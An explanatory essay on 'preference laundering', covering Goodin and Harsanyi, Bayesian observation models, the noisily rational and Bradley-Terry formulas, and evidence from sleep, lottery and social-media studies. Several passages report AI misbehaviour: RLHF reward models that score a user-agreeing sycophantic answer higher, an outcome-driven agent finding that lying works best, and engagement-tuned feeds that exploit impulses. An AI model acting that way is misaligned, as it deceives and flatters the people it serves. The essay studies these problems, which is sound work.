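# Preference laundering: should an agent learn what people choose, or what they would choose if fully rational?

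## What preference laundering means

Preference laundering means correcting or filtering people's preferences before counting them in a decision. Political philosophers and welfare economists developed the idea with governments in mind. An official who wants to give citizens what they want must decide whether to count preferences that rest on false beliefs or are plainly cruel. Designers of artificial intelligence now face a similar choice, because many of their systems learn what people want from what people choose, and people often choose badly by their own standards.

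*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) argues that a model can predict a person's behaviour well and still miss what the person values. Its example is someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets the habit. Suppose software that learns preferences does this person's shopping and has two years of receipts, nearly all of which include cigarettes. Should it learn that the person likes cigarettes and should never run out, or that the person would rather not smoke and the receipts are mostly a record of addiction?

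### The basic terms

A preference is a person's subjective ranking of one thing above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes two further properties that theorists usually assume. Completeness means that, for any two options, the person ranks one above the other or ranks them equally. Transitivity means that if the person ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, they also rank A at least as high as C. Theorists can usually represent a ranking with both properties as a utility function u, which gives each option a number so that u(A) > u(B) exactly when the person prefers A to B.

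In the simplest version, only the order of those numbers matters, so doubling them all changes nothing. To measure strength of preference, theorists use lotteries. They set the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0. If a person is indifferent between getting some middling outcome for certain and taking an 80 per cent chance of the best and a 20 per cent chance of the worst, the middling outcome gets 0.8. Utility in this sense is a summary of a ranking, whereas the older utilitarians used the word to mean an amount of pleasure.

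A revealed preference is a ranking that an observer infers from someone's choices, assuming that people choose what they prefer. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed going further and defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states. The simplest rule counts X as at least as good as Y for a person who picks X from some set that also contains Y. By that rule, a smoker who buys cigarettes when he could have bought chewing gum likes cigarettes at least as much as gum. Under Samuelson's definition, nobody can choose against their preferences. Most economists have not gone that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If preferences are instead mental states, choices are evidence of them and can be misleading.

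A bias is a systematic pull away from what a person prefers, such as a persistent false belief or an excessive weight on whatever is immediate. Unlike random slips, biases don't tend to cancel out over many observations. Evans and colleagues warn that if someone repeatedly passes over a preferred option because of the same bias, an observer who allows only for random slips will conclude that the person did not prefer it. This is a problem for inverse reinforcement learning, the standard technique for inferring goals from behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) describes the technique as assuming that the human is approximately optimal. Any such technique needs an observation model, meaning an assumed probability of each choice given the person's preferences, and a bias that the designer leaves out of that model ends up in the inferred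 preferences.

An idealised preference is what a person would prefer under stated better conditions. The philosopher Richard Arneson gives a typical version, the preferences someone would have after deliberating thoroughly with all the pertinent information, while calm, thinking clearly and making no reasoning errors. Philosophers have built full-information theories of a person's good on conditions like these, and some welfare economists pursue a related project called preference purification, in which they try to reconstruct the preferences behind mistaken choices. Nobody has observed a person under such ideal conditions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there seems to be no easy way to work out someone's ideally considered preferences from their actual preferences and circumstances.

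### Goodin's laundry

The laundry metaphor goes back to the political philosopher Robert Goodin. In *Laundering preferences*, a chapter first published in 1986, Goodin (1995) defended the kind of utilitarianism that judges a policy by how far it gives people what they want. Sadists are a problem for this view because it counts their satisfaction at someone's pain on the same terms as a starving person's satisfaction at a meal. Many philosophers respond by appealing to rights, which forbid a majority to do certain things to people however much it would enjoy doing them. Goodin thought this response premature and proposed trying to wash "dirty" preferences before giving up on preferences altogether.

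Goodin contrasts two ways to filter a collective decision. Rights filter the output by ruling out certain policies, while laundering filters the input by refusing to count certain preferences. The reason to filter the input, Goodin holds in *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*, the book that reprints the chapter, is that merely weighing some preferences is already an insult. If a majority wants to humiliate a minority and a constitutional right blocks the policy, the state has still weighed the wish to humiliate along with everyone else's wishes.

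Filtering out a preference needs a justification, and Goodin's most ambitious claim was that the justification often lies within the person's own preferences. A bare ranking leaves out why someone wants a thing, what else they want, and how their wants bear on one another. A planner who has that information can use it to decide which preferences to disregard. Goodin offered five grounds for doing so, and three of them apply to the smoker or someone like the smoker.

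One reason to set a choice aside is that it may not reflect what the person prefers. People choose with incomplete information, without knowing what they will want later, or under the influence of how the options were framed, so a planner who ignores such a choice may serve the preference behind it. Another reason is that people have preferences about their own preferences. A smoker may crave cigarettes but wish the craving would go away, and a planner who acts on that wish still defers to the smoker. Goodin also included preferences about preferences that a person has never acknowledged. He borrowed an example from Gerald Dworkin, in which a driver is fully aware of the risks of the road but still refuses to wear a seat belt. Dworkin thought the refusal very likely conflicted with the driver's own life plans and commitments, and Goodin took that conflict as a reason to set the refusal aside.

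The other two grounds concern dealings between people. Citizens might agree to drop their meddlesome wishes about each other if everyone else does too. The reason for adding up preferences may also limit which ones should count, an argument Goodin took from the economist John Harsanyi.

Elsewhere in the book, Goodin cites the World Health Organization's definition of addiction, which centres on trying to stop and being unable to. He concludes that failed attempts to quit are better evidence of a smoker's deeper preferences than continued smoking is. That seems right for someone who has tried to quit four times, but it helps less with someone who only occasionally says it would be nice to stop. Failed attempts are also behaviour, so Goodin still relies on behaviour, but he gives one kind more weight than another and needs a theory of addiction to decide which.

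In a footnote, Goodin raises a deeper difficulty, which is why the wish to be rid of a craving should outrank the craving itself. If preferences differ only in strength, a strong craving outweighs a weak wish to be free of it, and a planner has no reason to side with the wish automatically. Goodin's answer was that one must appeal to something further, such as people's self-respect or a distinction between what a person values and what moves them to act. That may be right, but the ranking of preferences doesn't include that distinction. Someone has to add it, and laundering was supposed to use only what is already in the preferences.

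Goodin also noticed that people launder some of their own preferences, and that whether they do so depends on the setting. Anthropologists who watched village meetings in Thailand reported that villagers often voted on public works differently from how they had said they would, and gave more weight to the good of the community as discussion went on. Voters in general back projects that will hardly begin to pay off before they die, which makes little sense as a private investment. Goodin explained that a person has several preference rankings and that different settings bring out different ones. If he is right, shop receipts record preferences in only one setting, and there may be no single ranking for a shopping agent to recover.

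### Mistakes and malice

In an essay on morality and rational behaviour, reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982), Harsanyi drew the distinction that an agent learning from choices needs most. He started from a principle he called preference autonomy: in deciding what is good or bad for someone, the ultimate criterion can only be that person's own wants and preferences. Yet he thought it absurd that anyone should have the same duty to help satisfy utterly unreasonable wants as reasonable ones. A utilitarian who measures pleasure can call a want irrational when its object gives no pleasure. Harsanyi had given up all such external standards, so he needed to find a basis within the person for separating reasonable wants from unreasonable ones.

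Harsanyi distinguished between manifest and true preferences. Manifest preferences are the ones a person's observed behaviour shows, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless logic or strong passing emotion. True preferences are the ones the person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. He thought only true preferences should define social utility. They are a kind of idealised preference, but calling them "true" suggests that the person already has them and that behaviour merely hides them.

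He also excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice, even when they are true preferences. He thought that utilitarian duties rest on general goodwill towards other people, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anybody to help that person hurt another out of spite. This reason does not depend on the preferences being mistaken. The spiteful person remains a member of the moral community, but "not with his whole personality".

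"Laundering" refers to two different operations. One removes mistakes, such as false beliefs, poor reasoning and weakness of will, and the other removes malice. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the word only for filtering preferences out, and uses "refining" where Harsanyi would speak of finding the true ones.) The two can be separated by asking whether a preference would survive if the person had every fact, all the time they needed to think and perfect self-command. The preference behind the smoker's purchases might well not survive, but a clear-headed, well-informed sadist can remain a sadist. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, makes the same point by drawing on David Hume, for whom full information and sound means-end reasoning are compatible with any goal, including harm to others. An AI system that served informed preferences would therefore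 still need further limits on what it may do.

This section is about removing mistakes from people's preferences. That can be justified to the person who holds the preference, on the grounds that they would want the corrected version if they saw the matter clearly. Removing malice needs a different justification, because a sadist may see the matter clearly and still object. That justification has to come from the victim's claims, or from how far other people can be obliged to satisfy a spiteful wish.

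Goodin tried to close the gap. He argued that a sadist enjoys degrading people only because people have a dignity that dogs lack. The sadist's pleasure therefore depends on a society that recognises human dignity, and Goodin thought policy should serve this implied preference over the cruel preference. The argument is ingenious but not very convincing, because it depends on a guess about why sadists enjoy what they do. It doesn't apply to a sadist who just likes to hear screaming. Even if the guess is right, the sadist might want dignity to be respected in general but violated in some cases. Goodin himself expected that laundering preferences thoroughly might require ideals that don't come from anyone's preferences. Harsanyi admitted that he knew of no clear criterion for telling legitimate interests from illegitimate ones.

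### Inferring, aiming and acting

Even with malice set aside, the smoker's case raises three questions that are easy to confuse: what the agent should infer about the smoker, what it should aim for on the smoker's behalf, and what it may do to pursue that aim.

The question of inference seems to be a factual one about how strong the smoker's craving is, how settled the wish to quit is, and what the smoker would choose after a month without nicotine. Answering it well doesn't commit the agent to any particular aim. A tobacco company, for example, would also want an accurate model of the smoker's weak moments. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) draws a similar distinction between the descriptive commitments of preference-based approaches, which concern how people decide, and the normative ones.

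Gabriel lists several candidates for what an agent should aim at: a person's instructions, their intentions, their revealed preferences, the preferences they would have if rational and informed, and their objective interests. Revealed preferences have the advantage of resting on data that the agent has, but he cites addiction and severe short-sightedness, among other things, as problems with them. Informed preferences avoid many of those errors, but the agent must then apply a corrective filter that it cannot learn from observation alone. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue more strongly against taking preferences at face value, because these often reproduce the failures that people say they want to escape. Some philosophers, including Voorhoeve in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, deny that satisfying even idealised preferences is what makes a life go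 well. Voorhoeve suggests measuring welfare by a list of goods that people with different outlooks can all recognise.

Suppose the agent has correctly inferred that the smoker would, on reflection, prefer to stop, and suppose this reflective preference is the right aim. The agent could still order the cigarettes, ask first, suggest nicotine patches, pretend to forget the item or refuse outright, and the aim alone doesn't determine which it should do. An agent that cared only about the outcome might find that lying works best, which is why Kazeev and Phan treat honesty as a limit on how an AI system may pursue its objective and refuse to trade it against results. Goodin had found the same jump from aim to method in libertarian politics, where it favors leaving people alone rather than intervening. Libertarians start from the modest claim that people usually know their own interests best and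 conclude that the way to further those interests is to let people do as they like, which does not follow.

Goodin thought his proposal fairly gentle. He wrote that a planner who launders a preference only disregards a vote or a demand, and does not force anyone to do anything. The difference between disregarding and forcing is real for a legislature weighing millions of demands, but much smaller for a shopping agent, because an agent that gives the smoker's request no weight does not buy the cigarettes.

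## How an observation model turns choices into preferences

To learn what a person wants, an agent has to infer the preferences that led to their choices. Researchers usually do this with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities from evidence. The rule needs an observation model, and the model researchers pick settles much of the dispute between revealed and idealised preferences before the agent sees any data.

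### Bayes' rule for preferences

In *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026) work through a simple case. Alice likes her home at different temperatures for exercise, work and relaxing. She is shown pairs of temperatures between 10 and 25 degrees Celsius and says which she prefers. From 19 answers, a learning system has to estimate her utility for every temperature and predict which she would prefer in new pairs.

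The system starts with a prior, which gives each candidate utility function a probability before Alice has answered anything. Benavoli and Azzimonti's prior can favour smooth curves, on which 19 and 20 degrees have similar utilities. The observation model gives the probability of each possible answer from a person with given utilities. After Alice answers, the system multiplies each candidate's prior probability by the probability that someone with those utilities would have answered as she did. It then rescales the products so that they add up to 1, which gives the posterior, the probability of each candidate given her answers.

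If the person may also be biased, each candidate has to combine a set of utilities with a set of biases, and the rule becomes

P(utility, biases | choices) ∝ P(choices | utility, biases) × P(utility, biases)

where the vertical bar means "given" and ∝ means "is proportional to". Evans and colleagues use a rule of this kind. Their candidates differ in what the person values and believes, how steeply the person discounts the future, whether they foresee their own changes of mind, and how much random error they make. The posterior covers all of these at once, so a conclusion about what someone values comes tied to a conclusion about how they go wrong.

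A designer can change the observation model without changing anything else. If Alice never makes mistakes, a single answer preferring 20 degrees to 14 rules out every utility function that puts 14 higher. If she slips at random, the same answer makes those functions less probable without ruling them out. If she can't feel small differences, her answers about 19 and 20 reveal little. Benavoli and Azzimonti write a separate observation model for each of these cases and keep the same prior. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same point about learning from sequences of actions, where a new theory of how the person acts requires only a new likelihood (the statistical term for the observation model).

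### The noisily rational model

Most research on inferring what people want uses the noisily rational model, according to *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still adopts it as the standard choice. It assumes that people pick better options more often and that all their errors are random. For two options A and B, it takes the form

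P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[U(A) − U(B)]))

where U(A) − U(B) is the utility gap, exp is the exponential function, and β is the precision, a number for how reliably the person picks the better option. With β = 1, a gap of 0 means that the person picks A half the time. A gap of 1 raises that to 73 per cent, a gap of 2 to 88 per cent and a gap of 3 to 95 per cent. A gap of −1 lowers it to 27 per cent. To run the formula backwards, an observer takes the natural logarithm of the odds. Someone who picks A 73 times in 100 has odds of 73 to 27, and the logarithm of that ratio is almost exactly 1.

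With more than two options, the probability of choosing each is proportional to exp(βU). Physicists call this the Boltzmann distribution, so many papers call such a person Boltzmann-rational. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows, the probability that they choose the best option approaches 1.

Choices depend only on β multiplied by the utility gap. A 73 per cent rate fits a gap of 1 with β = 1 just as well as a gap of 2 with β = 0.5, so fixing β sets the unit of utility. Under the formula, more consistent choices also imply a stronger preference. If one person picks tea over coffee 95 per cent of the time and another 73 per cent, the first person's inferred gap is about three times as large. That seems fair when people waver because the options are close. It's less fair to someone who always orders tea out of habit but barely prefers it, because only the prior stops that person's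 inferred gap from growing without limit.

A viewer chooses each evening between another episode of a series and going to sleep. An observer assumes that the gap in favour of the episode is +1, 0 or −1, and initially considers these equally likely. If the viewer picks the episode one evening, the formula gives that choice a probability of 0.73, 0.50 or 0.27, depending on the gap. Dividing each by their sum, 1.5, gives posterior probabilities of 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18. After 100 evenings, 73 of them with an extra episode, a gap of +1 is about 59,000 times as probable as a gap of 0. The observer is now practically certain that the gap is +1, but only on the assumption that the viewer's errors are random.

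Developers of chatbots rely on the same formula. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, and developers use the comparisons to fit a reward model, which predicts how much people will prefer an output. They then train the chatbot to produce outputs that score highly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe the widely used Bradley-Terry model, which is the noisily rational formula for two options with a learned reward in place of utility. Developers typically give β one fixed value for all annotators and comparisons, as Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. Often β doesn't appear in the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) explicitly sets the noise scale to 1 when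 deriving Bradley-Terry from a more general model. A fixed β treats all comparisons as equally reliable, whether the annotator is careful or exhausted and whether the question is easy or a trick.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of these methods, says that the choice of preference model "fundamentally shapes what can be learned", and gives cyclic preferences as an example. Suppose people choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each 73 per cent of the time. No three scores can reproduce that pattern, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit gives all three outputs the same score, so the reward model represents people as indifferent even though they had a clear preference in every pair.

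### Where an unmodelled bias goes

A common model of human ratings, which Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, set out in order to criticise it, separates systematic bias from random noise:

rating = true reward + bias + noise

Averaging many ratings removes the noise but not the bias. If one answer deserves a 6 and a more flattering answer deserves a 5, but raters add 2 points for flattery, the averages settle at 6 and 7. An agent that treats the average rating as an answer's true quality will pick the worse answer, and more ratings will make it more confident in that choice.

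The scale of RLHF may not dilute such effects, though people sometimes hope it will. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a systematic bias from distressed raters can survive aggregation, and examines what happens when shared working conditions push many raters in the same direction. Its numbers are illustrative, so it shows that the effect is possible but not how large it is.

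Shapira and colleagues prove a more exact result about sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to endorse a user's false belief. They take pairs of answers in which one agrees with the user and the other corrects the user, and average the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, the learned reward is higher on average for agreement exactly when this average is positive. A few overwhelming rejections of agreement can therefore outweigh many mild preferences for it. When the researchers scored agreeing and correcting answers with public reward models, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. This measurement doesn't link the higher rewards to particular raters. But the formula has no separate term for liking to hear agreement, so any such liking among raters is counted as quality.

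Lowering β, which treats people as less reliable, can't correct a mistaken preference inferred from choices between two options. If people pick A more than half the time, the best-fitting reward gap favours A at every β above zero, and halving β doubles the gap. A lower β does make an observer more cautious when data are scarce. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) prove that the probability the formula assigns to a mistaken choice under the person's true reward shrinks exponentially as β rises. They therefore advise designers who are unsure of β to guess low. They also estimated β from the choices of simulated people pursuing a known goal. This improved the inferred rewards when the people were short-sighted but not when they were over-optimistic, and the results were often still far worse than those from a correct model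 of the bias.

Horter and colleagues ran a harsher test. They built training data in which simulated annotators preferred an answer showing a known cognitive bias three times out of four. After training with β fixed at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1, the language model gave the unbiased answer to fewer than 2 per cent of questions in the larger of two test sets, compared with 42 per cent before any of this training. With an even split of biased and unbiased labels and β = 1, it managed 48 per cent. The three-to-one lean in the labels became a lean of about fifty to one in the answers. That is no surprise, since the last stage of training pushes the model towards whatever scores higher, even if annotators had been divided about it. (Their remedy lets β vary from one comparison to the next.)

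Not every mistake in an observation model is serious. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* shows that, under mild assumptions about human behaviour, the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the distance between the assumed model of the person and the true one. In its experiments with simulated biases and real demonstrations, small errors about people also led to small errors about rewards. This is reassuring if the designer's model is nearly right, but less so if the bias is large. *Human irrationality* (2021) found in simulations that wrongly assuming noisy rationality did much more damage than the differences between one irrationality and another.

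Ji and colleagues are optimistic for another reason. They think a rater's bias shouldn't, on average, stop the rater from identifying the best option. In their model, bias therefore stretches or squeezes the true rewards but keeps them in order. That is plausible for a judge who marks everyone harshly, but not for the smoker who buys cigarettes and regrets it, because the suspected bias makes the smoker rank the wrong option first.

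### One viewer, three readings

The viewer's choices can show how much inferred preferences depend on the observation model. Suppose another episode brings pleasure x tonight and tiredness y tomorrow, sleep has a value of 0, and β = 1. In the evening, the viewer picks the episode 73 per cent of the time. When choosing that morning for the same night, they pick it only 27 per cent of the time. By the formula, the episode's value is 1 higher than sleep's in the evening and 1 lower in the morning.

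Something like this happens to real people. In *Why Don't We Sleep Enough?*, Avery, Giuntella and Jiao (2022) gave activity trackers to 508 students in Oxford and Pittsburgh. At the start, only 43 per cent slept between seven and nine hours, although more than 90 per cent said their ideal was over seven. The researchers then paid some of the students for meeting bedtime and sleep targets that the students set themselves. These students slept longer, and the only activity they clearly cut was screen time, by about 40 minutes. The researchers suggest that the pleasure of another episode is immediate, while the tiredness comes later.

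A noisily rational model assumes that the gap in value between the episode and sleep is the same at all times. From evening choices alone, the observer infers a gap of +1, and an agent that relies on this will recommend the episode. With equal numbers of evening and morning choices, the viewer picks the episode half the time overall, so the observer infers a gap of 0. The inferred preference depends on when the designer collected the data, and a streaming service mostly has data from the evening. An observer with both sets of data could notice that something is wrong, because a gap of 0 predicts that the viewer will pick the episode 50 per cent of the time in both the evening and the morning, and neither prediction is correct. An observer with only evening data could not notice this, because a gap of +1 fits those data perfectly.

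Exponential discounting, the usual method, multiplies value by the same factor for each period of delay. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, note that this is the only kind of discounting under which a person never changes their mind just because time has passed. An observation model that assumes exponential discounting therefore has to treat the viewer's reversal as noise.

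Suppose instead that the viewer has a present bias, and multiplies the value of anything that isn't immediate by b = 0.5. In the evening the pleasure is immediate and the tiredness isn't, so x − 0.5y = 1. In the morning both are in the future, so 0.5(x − y) = −1. Solving the two equations gives x = 4 and y = 6, so without the bias, sleep is better by 2. The evening choices were therefore the mistake, and the agent should recommend sleep.

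But perhaps the mistake happens in the morning. *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2003) presents evidence that people exaggerate how much their future tastes will resemble their current ones. *Behavioral Economics* (Bushong, 2025), a set of lecture slides, summarises this as knowing which way one's tastes will change but underestimating by how much. Someone who has just eaten knows that pie will taste better when they are hungry, but underestimates how much better. The viewer, fresh in the morning, may likewise underestimate how much they will enjoy an hour of television after a day's work. Suppose the morning planner counts only half the pleasure and the evening judgement is accurate. Then x − y = 1 and 0.5x − y = −1. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.5x = 2, so x = 4 and y = 3. The episode is better by 1, and the agent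 should recommend it.

| Reading | Pleasure x | Tiredness y | Evening gap in the model | Morning gap in the model | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisily rational, equal evening and morning data | not separated | not separated | 0 | 0 | neither |
| Present bias, b = 0.5 | 4 | 6 | +1 | −1 | sleep, by 2 |
| Morning planner counts half the pleasure | 4 | 3 | +1 | −1 | episode, by 1 |

Present bias and the short-sighted morning planner fit the choices equally well but lead to opposite advice. An observer who starts out thinking the two hypotheses equally likely will still think so after a thousand more evenings and mornings, because both give every choice the same probability. The conflict doesn't depend on the factor of one half either. Any b between 0 and 1 fits the data exactly and makes sleep better by 1/b, while any fraction below 1 for the morning planner makes the episode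 better by 1. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites a more general proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that even favouring simpler models of the person doesn't remove this kind of ambiguity.

About 60 per cent of the students Avery and colleagues studied took up some form of commitment by setting themselves restrictive targets. This doesn't prove they knew their evening choices were mistakes, because students who underestimated the pleasure of television when planning in the morning would also want to restrict their evening choices. Students who showed more present bias in separate laboratory choices reported less sleep at the start and were more likely to commit themselves, which is stronger evidence of present bias in this group. That inference draws on data beyond bedtime choices and assumes that a bias measured in one kind of decision also operates in another.

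### Choosing the model and choosing the aim

Writing an observation model means choosing between revealed and idealised preferences. Under the noisily rational formula, the viewer prefers whatever they pick more often, which is revealed preference with an allowance for slips. A designer who includes present bias in the model treats part of the viewer's behaviour as error and infers utility from the rest. The resulting preference is idealised, at least with respect to that bias.

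The designer may not notice having made this choice, because the noisily rational formula looks like a neutral default. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, make this complaint about online platforms. They imagine a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips. A host who concludes that the guest loves chips will refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping the bowl disappears. In their view, platforms tend to build the host's inference into their models of users without stating it, so a platform could fail its users even if it cared only about their happiness.

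Kleinberg and colleagues describe a person as an impulsive self and a forward-looking self, and say openly that they will treat the forward-looking self's preferences as the "actual" ones. Horter and colleagues likewise state their assumption that people have true preferences which bias can obscure. Because these assumptions are stated, readers can dispute them, and there is reason to. The equations for present bias would fit equally well if the viewer, after long reflection, really did care twice as much about the present as about everything later. Skalse and Abate observe that when a person's preferences reverse over time, there is no longer an unambiguous sense in which one course of action is better. Their example is someone who buys a gym membership intending to exercise, but prefers to go home once exercise is the next step. Someone has to decide whether to count the earlier preference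 for exercising or the later one for going home.

An accurate model of a bias doesn't determine what an agent should aim for, just as it didn't for the tobacco company. An agent that attributes the viewer's choice to present bias has three values for the episode: +1 as the viewer feels in the evening, −1 as they feel in the morning, and −2 with the bias removed. A designer can tell it to maximise any of them. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) describes a music platform whose user wants calm music while working, but whose impulses keep them listening longer to something else. The platform earns more from longer sessions, so even if it understood this user perfectly, it could still play the music the user would rather avoid.

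For some purposes, a designer even wants to reproduce the bias. Skalse and Abate distinguish between learning rewards to imitate someone and learning them to find out what that person prefers. Imitation can succeed with a reward function that misdescribes the person's preferences. To predict whether the viewer will press play tonight, a designer can use the noisily rational model fitted to evening choices or either of the other two, since all three give 73 per cent.

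An agent with just the noisily rational model and evening data has only one number for the episode, +1. It will therefore still recommend the episode even if its designer tells it to serve the viewer's considered interests instead of the viewer's impulses.

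## What happens when choices are taken at face value

An agent that takes choices at face value has plenty of data, because everyone who uses a shop or a streaming service leaves a record of choices. Few people answer questions about their preferences. When the film site MovieLens asked members on its homepage how they expected to rate films they had not seen, they ignored 98.8 per cent of the 3 million prompts (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026, *You Know What You Will Like*).

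Face-value learning also lets anyone check the agent's predictions against what the person then chooses, whereas a claim about what someone would choose with full information and perfect self-command can't be checked this way. The designer doesn't need a theory of error either. If someone plans in the morning to sleep and then plays another episode at night, the designer doesn't have to decide which was the mistake.

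### Choices against written instructions

The obvious alternative is to let people say what they want. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared learning from choices with learning from written instructions in an online experiment with 267 American adults. Each person chose between two lotteries 13 times, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose lotteries for them. They had to spend at least a minute writing and could look back at their choices. For each person, one agent saw the 13 choices and another saw the instructions. Both ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The person then chose between 13 new pairs of lotteries, and the researchers counted how many of those choices each agent had predicted. People had a reason to take care, because their bonus could depend on a choice that one of the agents made for them.

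The agent with the past choices was right 74 per cent of the time, and the agent with the instructions 71 per cent. An agent that knew nothing about the person was right 65 per cent of the time, so neither kind of evidence added much. Two past choices were enough for an agent to do as well as it did with the written instructions, provided the choices weren't from the easy questions.

The instructions did poorly mostly because of how people wrote them. When Claude wrote a description of each person's preferences from the 13 choices, an agent using that description got 73 per cent right. Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the ones people wrote themselves.

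Choice data had the biggest advantage over instructions for people whose choices departed furthest from standard theory. Ellis and Huang looked for a kind of reversal that the economist Maurice Allais made famous. Someone might prefer a certain $30 to an 80 per cent chance of $40, yet prefer a 20 per cent chance of $40 to a 25 per cent chance of $30. The second decision differs from the first only in that both chances of winning are a quarter as large. Expected utility theory, which ranks lotteries by the average utility of their prizes, implies that this should not change which option the person prefers. Each person had four opportunities to show a reversal. The researchers' fitted estimates are 78 per cent correct from choices and 77 per cent from instructions for people who showed no reversals, and about 68 and 61 per cent for people who showed all four.

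Ellis and Huang suggest that people with many reversals have more complicated preferences, which are hard to put into words but still show in their choices. Another explanation is also possible, because the experiment scores agents by whether they match the person's later choices. If an Allais reversal is a mistake, an agent gets credit for repeating it, and an agent that follows an instruction such as "always take the higher average payout" loses credit whenever the person who wrote it chooses differently.

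Predicting a biased choice accurately is therefore poor evidence that an agent has served anyone well. An agent could predict the smoker's next cigarette purchase almost perfectly while the smoker still wanted to quit. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when stated and revealed preferences differ, for instance because of present bias. Their lotteries were a mild case because nothing in them was tempting the way a cigarette is.

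People were also bad at judging which agent was more accurate. When they had to hand their decisions to one of the two, 56 per cent of those for whom the choice mattered picked the more accurate one, which is not reliably better than chance. Giving an agent both kinds of evidence doesn't remove the problem, because the two often conflict. When they did, Claude followed the written instructions 67 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49 per cent of the time. Ellis and Huang attribute this to differences in how the two companies train their models. If they are right, a customer who switches from one model to the other also changes how much weight their instructions get relative to their habits, probably without knowing it.

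### Feeds that learn from engagement

Social media companies take choices at face value on the largest scale. They rank posts mainly by how likely a user is to click, watch, share or reply. But Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) observe in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* that people often engage with posts they don't endorse.

Kleinberg and colleagues, who imagined the party guest and the bowl of chips, built a model of what a platform can learn from the length of a session. While a viewer's forward-looking self is interested, each video is worth v on average, and watching it costs W, the value of whatever the viewer would otherwise be doing. After each video this interest continues with probability q. Once it has gone, an impulsive self can still keep the viewer watching. Each video sets off another with probability p, which the researchers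 call moreishness. Then

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both lines, the first term covers the videos the viewer wants to watch, and the second covers those they watch on impulse.

Suppose v = 2, W = 1, q = 0.8 and p = 0. Sessions last five videos on average, and the benefit is 5. The platform then changes its selection of videos, and the average session lengthens to eight. The benefit rises to 8 if the new videos hold the viewer's interest for longer (q = 0.875), but falls to 2 if they are only more moreish (p = 0.75). The platform observes the same average session length in both cases.

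If the platform keeps raising p, sessions reach ten videos and the benefit falls to zero at p = 5/6. If p goes any higher, the viewer stops opening the app, because in the model the forward-looking self makes that decision. Engagement drops from its peak to nothing, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going cold turkey. A platform that tunes moreishness to maximise engagement will therefore stop at the point where viewers are no better off with the app than without it. A viewer's return the next day is some evidence that the app is worth having, but it shows only that the expected benefit is not negative.

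In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested how closely a real feed resembles this. They recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets together and asked, for every tweet, whether the user wanted to see tweets like it.

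Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with engagement ranking than with a chronological feed. But users rated the engagement-ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones, a smaller difference than we would expect if time spent were a good measure of what people want. They rated the engagement-ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets in the chronological feed, and the engagement-ranked ones were also much angrier.

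Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each user's tweets, about twenty in all, by the user's own answers and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the user's political opponents and tweets attacking the user's own side. Attacks on the opponents stayed about as common as before. The pool was small, and engagement ranking had picked half of it, so it may have contained few polite tweets from the other side. Even so, some users apparently wanted the hostility when asked, which suggests that asking people what they want may not remove malice from their preferences. Harsanyi worried about malice that survives even full information and careful thought.

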